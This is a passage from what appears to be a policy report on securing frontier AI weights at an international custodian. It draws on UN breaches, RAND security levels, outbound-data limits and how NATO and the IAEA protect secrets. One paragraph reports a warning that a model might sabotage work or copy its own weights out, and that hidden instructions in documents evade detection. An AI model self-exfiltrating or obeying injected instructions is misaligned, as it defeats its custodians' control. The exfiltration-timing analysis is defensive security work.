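Chief information security officers, where they existed, were generally mid-ranking specialists who reported to the head of IT. This creates a conflict, because the head of IT has to keep services running cheaply and without interruption, while the security officer may want to take a server offline to patch it. If the head of IT says no, the organization's leadership may never hear about the disagreement. Flores Callejas and colleagues wanted security officers to be able to speak to the leadership directly, but did not insist on a separate department.

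Security staff also had to protect systems they had not chosen and sometimes did not know about. Departments and field offices often set up their own file-sharing accounts, websites or databases, known as shadow IT, when the official tools were slow, expensive or unsuitable. Some official systems were large, old programs that organizations had built in-house over many years for a closed local network and had since connected to the internet. A standard scan may not recognize an in-house program, and even if it finds a flaw, there is no software company to supply a patch.

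This helps explain the long patch gaps. The server the hackers used to get into the UN in 2019 ran an anti-corruption tracker for one office in Vienna, the sort of system a central IT team can easily overlook. Two years later, several organizations were still checking their networks for known flaws only once a year or less often. Seven left their field offices to manage their own laptops and phones, and about a third did not manage mobile devices centrally at all.

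Staff who broke security rules were rarely punished, because formal disciplinary procedures were slow and managers seldom used them for carelessness. The IAEA used a simpler method, temporarily suspending a person's access to its systems after repeated warnings. At other organizations, programme managers often saw security as a burden that slowed their real work. Interns, consultants and visiting delegates were also a problem, because they often logged in from their own devices and organizations had little power to discipline them.

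A custodian could avoid much of this. It would not need field offices in a hundred countries or decades-old payroll software, and it could allow only programs its security staff had approved to run on the machines holding the weights. The conflict between service and security would be harder to avoid, especially if the custodian ran the model for users. Members would complain about downtime, and a head of IT who answered to them might put off an urgent patch.

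### A shared problem with nobody in charge

UN organizations often share buildings, data centres and servers. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account at one organization can use these connections to enter another, a technique called pivoting. The second organization may not notice, because the traffic looks normal and comes from a network it trusts. The 2019 intruders moved from Vienna to Geneva within the UN's own network, and Flores Callejas and colleagues warned that the same could happen between separate organizations.

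Each organization pays the full cost of its own security, but some of the benefit goes to other organizations. An organization with few secrets may reasonably decide to spend little, even if it shares a data centre with one that has many. The usual remedy is a mandatory minimum standard for all. The UN system had published joint security guidelines as early as 1992, but in 2021 no single body was responsible for a common approach.

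Attempts by international organizations to work together on cybersecurity kept failing. In about 2013, IT chiefs planned a joint team to respond to attacks, but the organizations could not agree on how to pay for it. In 2018 and 2019, security officers ran two trial surveys of about 20 organizations, hoping to compare their defences every year. Senior managers rejected the idea. Some argued that the organizations were too different to compare, and others did not want to share their results, even with each other. The better-protected organizations were the keenest on common measures, perhaps because they had the most to lose from another organization's weak defences and their own results were less likely to embarrass them.

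The nearest thing to a common defence was the United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC), which the UN, UNDP and WHO set up in 1971 to share computers. By 2021 it offered 13 cybersecurity services, and organizations could choose which to buy, if any. Of the organizations under the unit's oversight, 17 had at some point bought UNICC's warnings about current threats, seven had bought its help finding unpatched flaws, and five had used its shared monitoring centre. The UN Secretariat, the largest part of the UN, bought none of UNICC's cybersecurity services.

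UNICC is not allowed to make a profit or run a deficit, so its clients must pay in advance for the development of any new service. The price falls as more clients join. Poorer organizations therefore tend to wait for others to join, and if enough wait, UNICC never builds the service. Some clients praised UNICC's work, while others thought private companies offered better value. The inspectors decided against making its services compulsory, partly because this would have given it a monopoly.

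### Help that immunity does not forbid

The UN's lawyers told Flores Callejas and colleagues that a host state's duty to protect an organization's premises and archives extends to its digital files. The organization has no duty to tell the host state about a hack. About a third of organizations said they reported attacks to national law enforcement, but few did so routinely. Some doubted that the host's police could help or worried about exposing confidential files, and others had never considered reporting.

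Immunity allows more cooperation with the host state than many security officers seem to have realized. An organization may ask its host for help at any time, as long as this does not compromise its independence. Dutch intelligence services stopped an attempt to hack the OPCW in 2018, and the ICC accepted Dutch help after it was hacked in 2023. An organization that avoids working with its host out of caution may be giving up its best defence, unless the host itself is the threat.

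Immunity rules out compulsory inspection by a national regulator. UN organizations have their own auditors, who have prompted some improvements. UNESCO created the post of chief information security officer after an audit, and ICAO and the UN Population Fund drew up multi-year security plans. But auditors can only make recommendations, and few of the committees that oversee them had a member who knew much about IT security. The inspectors could not compel disclosure either, and only 11 organizations gave them extracts from their risk registers, the internal lists of what might go wrong and how to prevent it. Without immunity, a national regulator could have ordered the other 16 to hand theirs over.

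States could give a custodian's inspectors that power in its founding treaty. They would also have to agree on who the inspectors would be, since anyone who knew the defences well enough to judge them would also know how to get around them.

### What became of the recommendations

The inspectors made five formal recommendations. They wanted the head of each organization to report to its governing body on cybersecurity by the end of 2022, and the governing body to respond with guidance. They asked UNICC to set up a fund for donations by the same date, so that it could develop shared services without waiting for clients to pay, and asked the UN General Assembly to invite states to contribute. They also asked the Secretary-General to report on bringing physical security and cybersecurity closer together.

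UNICC opened an account for the fund in 2022, according to UNICC (2024), a paper setting out its director's plans. The General Assembly did not respond until December 2023, one annual session later than the inspectors had asked. It then requested the Secretary-General, and invited the heads of the other organizations, to carry out the "relevant" recommendations, leaving them to decide which ones were relevant. The fund formally launched on 22 April 2024 (UNICC 2024), and that July UNICC named Luxembourg as the first donor (UNICC 2024). The account had therefore been open for at least 19 months before any government contributed.

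UNICC had sold cybersecurity services to 45 organizations by 2021, and by April 2024 it counted more than 60 clients for them. It employed over 200 cybersecurity specialists, which it said was ten times as many as any other UN body. If so, the next-largest team had only about 20 people to cover everything from phishing emails to round-the-clock monitoring.

UNICC also reported that it detected a 500% increase in attacks on the UN system between 2021 and 2023. Part of that increase may reflect the growing number of networks it monitored. UNICC also had reason to stress the danger, because the paper was an appeal for donations. But it described the lack of a minimum level of protection across the UN system in much the same terms as the inspectors had three years earlier. It complained, too, that governments often paid for security at one favoured agency at a time, which duplicated work and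 left gaps between agencies.

### Three more breaches

In March 2024 an extortion gang stole personnel and procurement data from UNDP by attacking servers in UN City, a Copenhagen complex that houses several UN organizations. Three years earlier, the inspectors had noted that ransomware gangs, which lock or steal files and demand payment, had mostly spared the UN system.

In January 2025 a hacker using the name Natohub claimed to have stolen documents from ICAO, which sets standards for civil aviation. ICAO confirmed that the hacker had obtained about 42,000 records from its recruitment database, covering applications made between 2016 and 2024. It later put the number of people affected at 11,929. The records included names, dates of birth and employment histories. A foreign intelligence service that stole the same kind of database from an organization holding AI weights would have the names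 and career histories of people who might soon be working near the weights.

The third breach was the theft of Gaza households' data from the World Food Programme in May 2026.

These organizations did not look like the weakest in 2021. Flores Callejas and colleagues had singled out UNDP for carefully defining how much risk it would accept, and had named ICAO and the World Food Programme among four organizations that reported checking continuously for unpatched flaws. The organizations may have described themselves too generously. Their defences may also have been good by UN standards, and the hackers may have got in by a route unrelated to patching. Well-run organizations may also be more likely to notice a breach and admit it, in which case worse breaches happened elsewhere without becoming public.

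The UNDP and ICAO thefts became public because the thieves announced them, one group to extort money and the other apparently to sell the data or show off. Espionage seldom becomes public this way, so the known breaches since 2022 are better evidence about criminals than about the intelligence services that would want AI weights.

### Cuts in 2025 and 2026

The UN's finances got worse during these years, mainly because the United States and other members paid late or not at all. Members approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, down from $3.72 billion in 2025. The Secretary-General had proposed an even lower budget, which would have abolished nearly a fifth of regular-budget posts.

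Most UN organizations do not record security spending separately, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from security. Some harm to security still seems likely. Where general IT officers handle security in their spare hours, losing one leaves the others with less time for it. Someone also has to close the accounts of every employee who leaves. Staff who expect to lose their jobs may be easier for a foreign intelligence service to recruit, and the inspectors had already listed disgruntled employees as a threat. The cuts might help if they forced organizations to share services or switch off old systems, but that usually costs money at first.

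For a custodian, the cause of the shortfall matters more than its size. The UN's members had approved its budget, but some did not pay their share. A country annoyed with a custodian could also weaken its security by withholding payment, without hacking or sanctions. The founding states could guard against this by paying several years' security costs in advance, though finance ministries tend to dislike such arrangements.

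### Companies and governments fail too

Companies and governments can also be slow to patch. The SharePoint flaw that let hackers into the UN was used against them too. In 2017 the American credit bureau Equifax lost data on about 147 million people through a flaw it had left unpatched for two months after a fix was available. That delay was about as long as the ICRC's, even though Equifax's business was handling sensitive data. Two years earlier, the US government had lost the background-check files of more than 21 million people, including many with security clearances.

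UN organizations may be no worse at routine security than companies or ministries of similar size. The inspectors did not make that comparison, and nobody else seems to have made it rigorously.

A security failure can have heavier consequences for a company than for an international organization. Equifax's chief executive left within weeks, and the company agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with American regulators and states. The UN faced no such penalty over the 2019 intrusion. A company's chief executive can also order every department to use the same log-in system by a certain date, but the UN Secretary-General cannot give such an order to WHO or ICAO, which answer to their own members.

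A custodian outside the UN system would not have to persuade sister agencies of anything, but it would still have to report to its members. Flores Callejas and colleagues urged organizations to be open with their governing bodies while taking the utmost care not to endanger their defences. That is sensible advice for an agency worried mainly about criminals. At a custodian, however, a report detailed enough for members to judge whether the security budget was adequate could also show their intelligence services where to attack.

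## The security that frontier AI weights require

A part-time security officer may be enough to keep out amateurs, but a state that badly wants a frontier model could spend hundreds of millions of dollars trying to steal it. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government to work out what defences weights need against each kind of attacker.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

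RAND lists 38 methods an attacker could use to steal weights and sorts them into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, stealing log-ins, breaking the system that controls access, and getting around that system, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, eavesdropping and other unusual access to networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and recruiting or planting staff.

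International organizations have already faced several of the attack methods on RAND's list. The hackers who breached the UN and the ICRC used flaws for which a patch existed, the first method on the list. Sergey Cherkasov's internship at the ICC would count as "candidate placement". The list also includes an armed break-in and a military takeover, against which an international organization has little defence besides its host state.

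RAND divides cyber operations into five classes of operational capacity, from OC1 (amateur attempts) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states). One intelligence agency can carry out both OC4 and OC5 operations. According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Eight of the 38 attack methods are realistic only in OC4 and OC5 operations.

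Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, and each level includes everything in the levels below it:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Time to patch main systems | Security team | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two weeks, or a month in difficult cases | Possibly one person | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 21 days | Qualified people on call at all hours | None specified |
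| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | 7 days for critical patches | At least 24 people, or 5% of staff if that is more | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | As SL3 | About 100 people | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | As SL3 | As SL4 | 8 |

An independent layer is one that should hold even if all the others fail. State hackers often know of flaws that nobody else has discovered, so defenders have to assume that some layers will fail.

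SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice. At SL1, an organization encrypts the weights, records who opens them and requires two-factor authentication for sensitive accounts. At SL2, it also keeps the weights off laptops, stores its logs where nobody can edit them and pays outsiders to test its defences. Intruders cleared the UN's logs in 2019, so the UN apparently fell short of SL2 on log storage.

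From SL3 upwards, the organization assumes that an attacker may already be inside. Authorized staff can work with the weights only through programs that let them run or adjust the model without copying it, or on an isolated network. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and no more than 20 may have the ability to copy the weights.

At SL4, the weights sit on physically separate machines, and the hardware limits how much data can leave. Nobody may bring a phone near these machines. The chips should use confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. At SL5, the network is completely isolated, someone supervises every visitor and staff member, and hardware and software come only from the organization itself or extremely reliable suppliers.

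The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND claims that SL1 through SL4 would "likely" stop the matching attackers, but only that SL5 could plausibly do so. In 2024 it considered SL5 impossible with the technology of the time, and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

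### Where the three break-ins fall on the scale

The GRU's operation against the OPCW was probably OC4. The GRU is among the world's leading state hackers, and it sent a trained team abroad with special equipment. But the team's earlier trips and carelessness suggest the work was fairly routine. The main doubt about this rating comes from the unfamiliar equipment in the car boot.

The 2019 UN intrusion is harder to classify. The intruders seem to have chosen machines carefully, which suggests espionage and therefore OC4. But they cleared logs clumsily, which is more like OC3 or below, and they may have found the server in an untargeted scan. The ICRC intruders were most likely OC4, because they used code written for particular servers. They could also have been a criminal group at OC3, especially if the person who offered Red Cross data for sale really had it.

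None of the three looks like OC5. But national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so an OC5 intrusion at any of these organizations could have gone unnoticed.

An attacker's class limits what it can do, but how much of that capability it needs depends on the victim's defences. The UN's server had gone about four months without the fuller fix and the ICRC's about two, so a capable state hacker could get in with attack code that anyone could download. Both delays exceeded the one-month maximum for SL1, the lowest level, although the ICRC's monitoring and segmentation were better than SL1 requires. RAND warns that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another.

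The break-ins are therefore weak evidence of how a well-patched organization would fare against the same attackers. Patching would have fixed the two flaws they used, but an OC4 attacker might have had an undiscovered one to use instead. A custodian that only corrected the mistakes of the UN and the ICRC would reach about SL1 or SL2, which RAND does not expect to stop even a criminal syndicate.

The OPCW's case differs because patching was irrelevant. The defence that would have mattered most, removing Wi-Fi from the machines that hold the weights, first appears at SL4.

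### A first standard for SL5

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) begin to turn RAND's highest security level into detailed requirements. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies and specialists from governments and data centres. The first draft, dated March 2026 and published that May, focuses on measures that take years to prepare.

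The assumed attacker is equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion, expertise years ahead of public knowledge, and access built up by a state over decades. Such a budget is plausible. If a leading training run costs $6.6 billion in 2028, as Abecassis and colleagues project, a state that spent $1 billion stealing the resulting model would still spend far less than it would on training one.

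The design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. Inside it are "weight enclaves", smaller isolated networks for the machines that handle the weights. Only tested and digitally signed programs may run in an enclave, so engineers cannot try out new code there. Each enclave must fit in one building, and staff must carry any large transfer between enclaves on encrypted drives.

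The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold top-secret intelligence. The secure area is fully enclosed, normally without windows, and staff enter through pairs of interlocking doors that let one person through at a time. Shielding stops radio signals from leaking out, and there are no wireless devices. The racks that hold the weights need a second shield that cuts signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Adding all this to an ordinary office block in Geneva would be hard, so a custodian would probably need a new building.

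Hardware takes even longer. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that decrypt the weights only inside the chip, hide them from the computer the chip is plugged into, and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have some of these protections, but they rely partly on the computer's main processor, and commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attack. A buyer therefore has to persuade the manufacturer to add the missing features before it finishes designing the chip. Large AI companies might manage this, but a custodian buying a few thousand chips would probably have to take what was on sale.

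Staffing is the other slow part. Staff fall into five levels of sensitivity, and each higher level brings deeper background checks and closer monitoring. Only those at the top level may enter the secure area without an escort, and two of them must be there at all times. They also accept restrictions that continue after they leave the job. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a company can vet people well enough without government help, and they have not settled how to vet foreign citizens to an equivalent standard. An international custodian would have the problem of vetting foreign citizens with almost its entire staff.

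The target is for AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. They may never use it, or may use it only for their most dangerous models. If states agreed in 2027 to set up a custodian, it would still have to choose a site, hire staff and order chips, so it would be unlikely to reach SL5 by the end of the decade.

### What SL5 would rule out

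Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 mainly for an AI company that uses its best model internally to do research. The secure network has no external connections, so customers could not reach the model over the internet. A year earlier, in the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) listed as an open question whether anyone could keep running a model for users at SL5.

This makes a live service much harder for a custodian than cold storage. Member states want a working model if their supplier cuts them off, and would presumably want to use it from their own capitals. Users could travel to a secure building, or each member could build a secure room with a protected line to the model. The draft allows encrypted links between secure sites, but Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can protect long-distance links against the most capable states. RAND suggests developing sealed devices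 that can run a model but cannot output its weights, though in 2024 nobody had built one for frontier models.

The rule that an enclave must fit in one building also conflicts with some international proposals. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey suggest that data centres in several countries could share a training run, which normally requires the sites to exchange large amounts of data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under their rules, or may need a different method, such as exchanging updates once a day on physical drives. A partnership of mid-sized economies might therefore have to choose between putting its best model in one member's territory and accepting weaker security.

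### The bill

The only published cost estimate is in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, the lead author on RAND's 2024 study. The paper proposes that the American government build full-scale SL5 data centres, and puts the cost at "tens of billions" of dollars. It does not separate the cost of security from that of the chips and electricity any large data centre needs. Even $10 billion would be nearly three times the UN's regular budget for 2026.

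A custodian could use a smaller site. Nevo also proposes pilot sites that would run models without training them, but gives no price for them. Cold storage should be cheaper still, because it needs no AI chips while the weights are offline.

The staff alone would strain a typical international organization. If each specialist costs €150,000 a year, which is only a guess, the 100 people RAND suggests for SL4 would cost €15 million a year, almost a fifth of the OPCW's total planned spending for 2026. Such a team would be half the size of UNICC's, and according to UNICC, no other UN body has even the 24 people RAND suggests for SL3.

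### How long a copy takes

Frontier AI weights are so large that a defender can slow their theft by limiting the speed of outgoing connections. The time needed to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the connection speed in bits per second. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. At 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second, copying it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

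An intruder who can wait can use a much slower connection. The hackers at the ICRC had about 70 days, which would be long enough to remove the whole terabyte at an average of 1.3 megabits per second.

To make the copy take a year, the defender has to limit the transfer rate to about 250,000 bits per second (0.25 megabits), which is the same 8 × 10¹² bits divided by the 31.5 million seconds in a year. The limit has to apply to all connections combined, since otherwise an intruder could use several at once. It also has to be physical, such as a cable that cannot carry more, because an intruder with an administrator's account could switch off a software limit.

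A year is less safe than it sounds. RAND points out that a thief may not need the full file. A model often still works well with each weight rounded to 4 bits, which halves the size in this example, and even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous for some designs. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, published in 2026, is about this problem and, like RAND, favours strict limits on uploads. RAND advises defenders to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the actual size, which here means 100 gigabytes:

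| Outbound limit | Time to copy 1 TB | Time to copy 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1.3 Mbit/s | 70 days | 7 days |
| 0.25 Mbit/s | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 12.7 kbit/s (5% of the file a year) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 2.5 kbit/s (1% of the file a year) | 100 years | 10 years |

Under the one-year limit, an intruder who went unnoticed for 70 days would leave with 19% of the file, nearly twice RAND's margin. A limit of 5% a year, which RAND gives as an example for SL4, would reduce the share stolen to about 1%. At SL3, RAND suggests a limit of 1% a year for staff allowed to run their own code on the weights, but does not apply it to every connection.

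RAND's physical limit on data leaving an isolated SL5 network is 50 gigabytes a month. That would allow 60% of a 1-terabyte model to leave in a year, which is surprisingly high, although several people must review anything that leaves. A custodian would do better to set the limit as a share of each model's size. Thiergart and colleagues also require a physical limit but don't specify a number.

### The price of a slow connection

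Text takes up little space, so a slow connection can still serve some users. Models produce text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word, or roughly four bytes. A limit of 0.25 megabits per second would let through about 8,000 tokens a second, enough for some 160 people at once if each receives 50 tokens a second. The stricter limit of 5% a year would be enough for only eight people.

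A custodian could therefore serve a few government offices while tightly limiting outgoing data to protect the weights, but could hardly replace a commercial service for whole countries. Compression would help because, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, text compresses much better than weights do. The paper proposes that the most capable model send only very short answers to a weaker model outside, which writes the full reply. This may not work well for long or unusual tasks.

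The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about limits on outbound data. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they would harm legitimate users without stopping thieves. Anthropic seems to side with the first group, since it limits outbound data to protect its models, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). The same paper suggests letting a message leave only if it matches an incoming request, so that malware inside could not start sending data by itself.

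### What an outbound limit does not stop

A limit on the network would not stop a dishonest technician from quickly carrying out the terabyte of weights on a disk, or a host state from seizing the building. To guard against theft by insiders, the custodian would need to search people at the door, encrypt the disks and never let anyone be alone with the machines.

The limit also protects only the copy behind it. The developer has its own copies, and there may be others in backups or at laboratories that test the model. Attackers can also use distillation, collecting a model's answers and training another model to imitate them. The connection is supposed to let answers through, so the custodian would have to look for suspicious patterns of questions.

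A limit also doesn't protect the knowledge of how to build such models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal this knowledge. An employee could pass some of it on in a few lines of code or a brief conversation. The paper proposes another set of five security levels, the highest of which includes isolated buildings and limits on travel and communication.

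A custodian that only stored and ran finished models would need to know relatively little about how the developer trained them. The international projects described earlier would train their own models, so they would have to keep their training methods secret as well as the weights.

### What the developers have reached

States might accept a custodian that fell short of SL5 if AI companies did too. In 2024, Belfield noted that no AI company had reached SL3. By May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were still far behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate, since companies do not publish their level. Some researchers still had weights on their laptops, which RAND rules out from SL2 upwards.

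Company promises were not much more ambitious. Nevo criticized Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI for committing to no specific measures. Both companies may have changed their plans since then. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, though they may not endorse all of it.

If developers have kept moving at about the pace Thiergart described, the better-secured ones are probably between SL3 and SL4 in late 2026, though this is a guess that outsiders have no good way to check. It seems safer to conclude that none had reached SL5 by March 2026, when the draft still described it as a goal for 2028 or 2029.

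Matching the developers' security would be a considerable achievement for an international organization, but its copy of the weights would still add to the risk of theft. If the developer and the custodian each have a 10% chance of a theft over some period, and these chances are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 19%. If the custodian is weaker, attackers will concentrate on it. A developer could reasonably object to depositing its best model even with an equally secure custodian, unless the custodian kept the weights in a form that was much harder to steal.

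An international body would have to trust people whom no single government had fully vetted, and AI developers share this difficulty. Thiergart said that American AI companies relied on many foreign engineers they could not replace, and that US security clearances were too slow for the industry.

### AI as a burglar's tool

RAND's experts estimated in 2024 what each class of attacker could do, and AI has since made some attacks easier. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart mentioned that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find an unknown flaw in the core of Linux, an operating system that many servers use. A report that researchers had used Fable 5 to find software flaws triggered the June 2026 cut-off.

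RAND asks for only two independent layers against criminals but four against leading state hackers, partly because undiscovered flaws used to be scarce and expensive. If AI lets criminals find such flaws cheaply, a group with a good model could move from OC3 towards OC4 without hiring anyone, and two layers may no longer be enough for SL3.

AI could also shorten the time available for patching. Working attack code for the flaw used to breach the ICRC became public about ten days after the fix, but a capable model might write such code within hours. A system patched at RAND's seven-day deadline for critical patches would then be exposed for most of a week, and the UN's old one-month rule would offer almost no protection.

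Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. But Nevo expects attackers to adopt new tools faster, because defenders have to test the tools and get approval before changing important systems. International organizations may be slower than most, given how long they take to agree on budgets. They may also get the best tools late, as the EU's cybersecurity agency did with Mythos 5.

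The model itself could also become a threat. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a model with goals its developers did not intend might sabotage work or try to copy its own weights out of the building. An outsider might also hide instructions in a document that the model reads, and there is still no reliable way to detect such instructions when the attacker is skilled. The researchers want staff to hold all incoming data in a separate area for screening. Many of the defences against spies, including the limit on outbound data, would also help, but the first draft has no measures designed specifically for a model that acts against its custodian.

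## International bodies that already guard secret technology

The SL5 standard does not yet settle how to vet foreign staff, but several multinational bodies have dealt with the problem for more than fifty years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), NATO and the uranium company Urenco all handle secrets that belong to more than one country. Each has suffered at least one serious or embarrassing theft. Their records suggest that secrecy depends heavily on which states are members, not that multinational bodies cannot keep secrets at all.

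### The IAEA keeps some secrets out of its own hands

The IAEA checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and other civil plants to weapons. These checks, known as safeguards, give inspectors access to plant designs, some of which are commercial secrets or could help another country build a bomb. The agency has about 180 member states, including several pairs of enemies, so it resembles a worldwide custodian of AI weights more closely than NATO or Urenco does.

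The International Atomic Energy Agency's early safeguards rules, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), require it to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". Employees may share confidential information only with the Director General and with colleagues he has authorized to see it for their work. The agency also grades documents by sensitivity and controls the higher grades more tightly.

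A less common protection is that the IAEA does not always need its own copy of sensitive documents. Under its standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, it asks for only the minimum information it needs. A state can keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, where inspectors may read them but not take them away, so someone who hacked the IAEA's Vienna headquarters would not find them there.

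The IAEA hires its own staff and has no intelligence service to investigate them. More than 900 people from 95 countries worked on safeguards when Aparo headed the safeguards department, he says in *Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification*. The inspected states therefore take their own precautions. They can refuse a particular inspector, and they decide how to show classified material. Under a US regulation published by FindLaw, a nuclear plant gives an IAEA representative access to such material when the US nuclear regulator has authorized it in writing. The IAEA's own auditors inspect its security.

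### The old server in Vienna

On 25 November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo posted the email addresses of scores of experts who had worked with the IAEA and urged the agency to investigate Israel's nuclear activities. The IAEA acknowledged the theft two days later. Its spokeswoman told the Associated Press (2012) that the data came from an old server, which the agency had shut down some time before. She said the agency's own experts had been working on a possible weakness in the server before the hack.

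Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012), a post on a specialist blog, adds that nobody had wiped the machine. If so, the IAEA could have prevented the theft with almost no effort.

Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said the break-in had happened several months earlier. He admitted, "We don't know everything", but was confident that no safeguards information had been stolen, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers didnt steal sensitive nuclear information*. Parastoo then published more data, which it said proved it could reach "highly sensitive information". The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information* reports that the agency declined to comment on the second release.

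Amano was probably right about that server, since a group that had inspection files would likely have shown those off instead of email addresses. But the public learned of the theft, like the later one at ICAO, only because the thieves wanted attention.

Iran seems to have obtained IAEA documents more discreetly. In 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Iran had acquired confidential agency files in the 2000s and used them to prepare cover stories for inspectors. The evidence came from an Iranian archive that Israeli agents stole in 2018. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, confirmed in 2025 that Iranian authorities had held agency documents. It is not publicly known how they got them, and the agency might never have found out without the Israeli theft.

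### NATO relies on its members' clearances

NATO's 32 member states share war plans, intelligence and details of their communications systems. A common security policy sets four grades of secrecy, from NATO Restricted to Cosmic Top Secret, and members agree to protect each other's documents to the same standard. Anyone who handles documents above the lowest grade needs a security clearance, which a government grants after looking into the person's past, finances and contacts.

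NATO leaves security clearance investigations to its members, each of which has a National Security Authority responsible for clearing its own citizens. An Estonian who wants a sensitive job at NATO must pass checks in Estonia, as the Estonian Security Police's *Annual Review 2008* explains. The national services can look up criminal records, question former colleagues and ask foreign partners for information, but an international secretariat could do little of this by itself.

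Before a computer network can carry NATO secrets, a designated authority must accredit it by examining its design and defences. The authority can refuse to let the network operate or connect to other networks. NATO's own security office also inspects how members protect the alliance's information, so members are not checked only by their own authorities.

Information about nuclear weapons has further protection. The agreement covering it, printed in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (2020), denies access to anyone who has the right rank, post or clearance but does not need the information for their work. The agreement makes the Secretary General responsible for checking that NATO and its members have taken the required measures.

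Under this system, a German officer can hand a secret document to an Estonian colleague without investigating him, because Estonia already has. But a Russian spy headed Estonia's National Security Authority for more than two years.

### Herman Simm

Herman Simm was a police officer in Soviet Estonia, where he informed for the KGB. After independence he rose to head the national police, but he left in 1995 feeling badly treated and joined the defence ministry that August. The Estonian Security Police say that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, recruited him the same year through a former KGB officer posing as a businessman.

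The Security Police had 10 days for the background check and found no reason to reject him. Later checks found nothing suspicious either. The KGB had left no lists of its officers or agents in Estonia, so the investigators could not look him up. They also needed evidence to refuse a clearance, because the applicant could challenge the decision in court.

Simm took charge of protecting state secrets at the ministry in 2001. Before Estonia joined NATO in 2004, the alliance's experts examined the country's system for protecting secrets and approved it. They may have been right about the safes, registers and procedures, but they could not tell from these that Simm worked for the SVR.

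In June 2004 Simm became head of the ministry's security department and of Estonia's National Security Authority. He managed the exchange of secret documents with NATO and the European Union and issued the certificates that allowed Estonian officials to see them. He became an adviser in late 2006 but kept his access to top-secret material.

Investigators counted at least 386 classified documents that the Estonian official had collected for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Only 24 contained Estonian state secrets. The other 362, or 94%, contained classified information from foreign states and international organizations, including material on communications, data security and counter-intelligence.

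Another 2,908 documents were for internal use, bringing the total to 3,294, the minimum reported in *Toots warns of increasing espionage* in The Baltic Times. *The damage done by Simm is now said to be considerable*, in Maclean's, reports that a classified NATO study called Simm the "most damaging" spy in the alliance's history. The investigators counted no top-secret documents, but they could count only those they had found evidence of.

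From about 1999 Simm's handler was an SVR officer living under a false Portuguese identity, an "illegal" like the man who later nearly joined the International Criminal Court. They met abroad, often during Simm's official trips or holidays. The Security Police opened a criminal case in May 2008, watched Simm for almost four months and arrested him that September, when he had been spying for 13 years. It is not publicly known what first made them suspicious. The police thanked people who had reported approaches by the handler, and there are unofficial claims that another country tipped them off.

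An Estonian court sentenced Simm to twelve and a half years in prison in February 2009. NATO withdrew the accreditation of two Russian diplomats in retaliation for the spying, according to the Associated Press (2019). NATO had no court to try Simm, so it depended on Estonia to punish him as well as to vet him.

Countries have failed just as badly on their own. The Estonian Security Police point to Robert Hanssen, who sold secrets to Moscow from inside the FBI on and off for about 22 years. Simm's case is therefore poor evidence that alliances catch spies later than single governments do, though it is better evidence that each new member gives an adversary another place to look for recruits.

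### Urenco and the veto of three governments

Most nuclear power stations need uranium in which one form, uranium-235, is more concentrated than in nature. Centrifuges raise the concentration by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. The same machines can raise it far enough to produce material for a bomb, so good centrifuge designs are closely guarded secrets.

In March 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo, under which they pooled their centrifuge work and set up Urenco. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971) creates a Joint Committee with one representative from each country. The committee must make all its decisions unanimously. It rules on classification and security, and on any proposal to transfer information, grant licences or export equipment outside the three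 countries. It also approves the sites of major plants, and Urenco must obey its orders.

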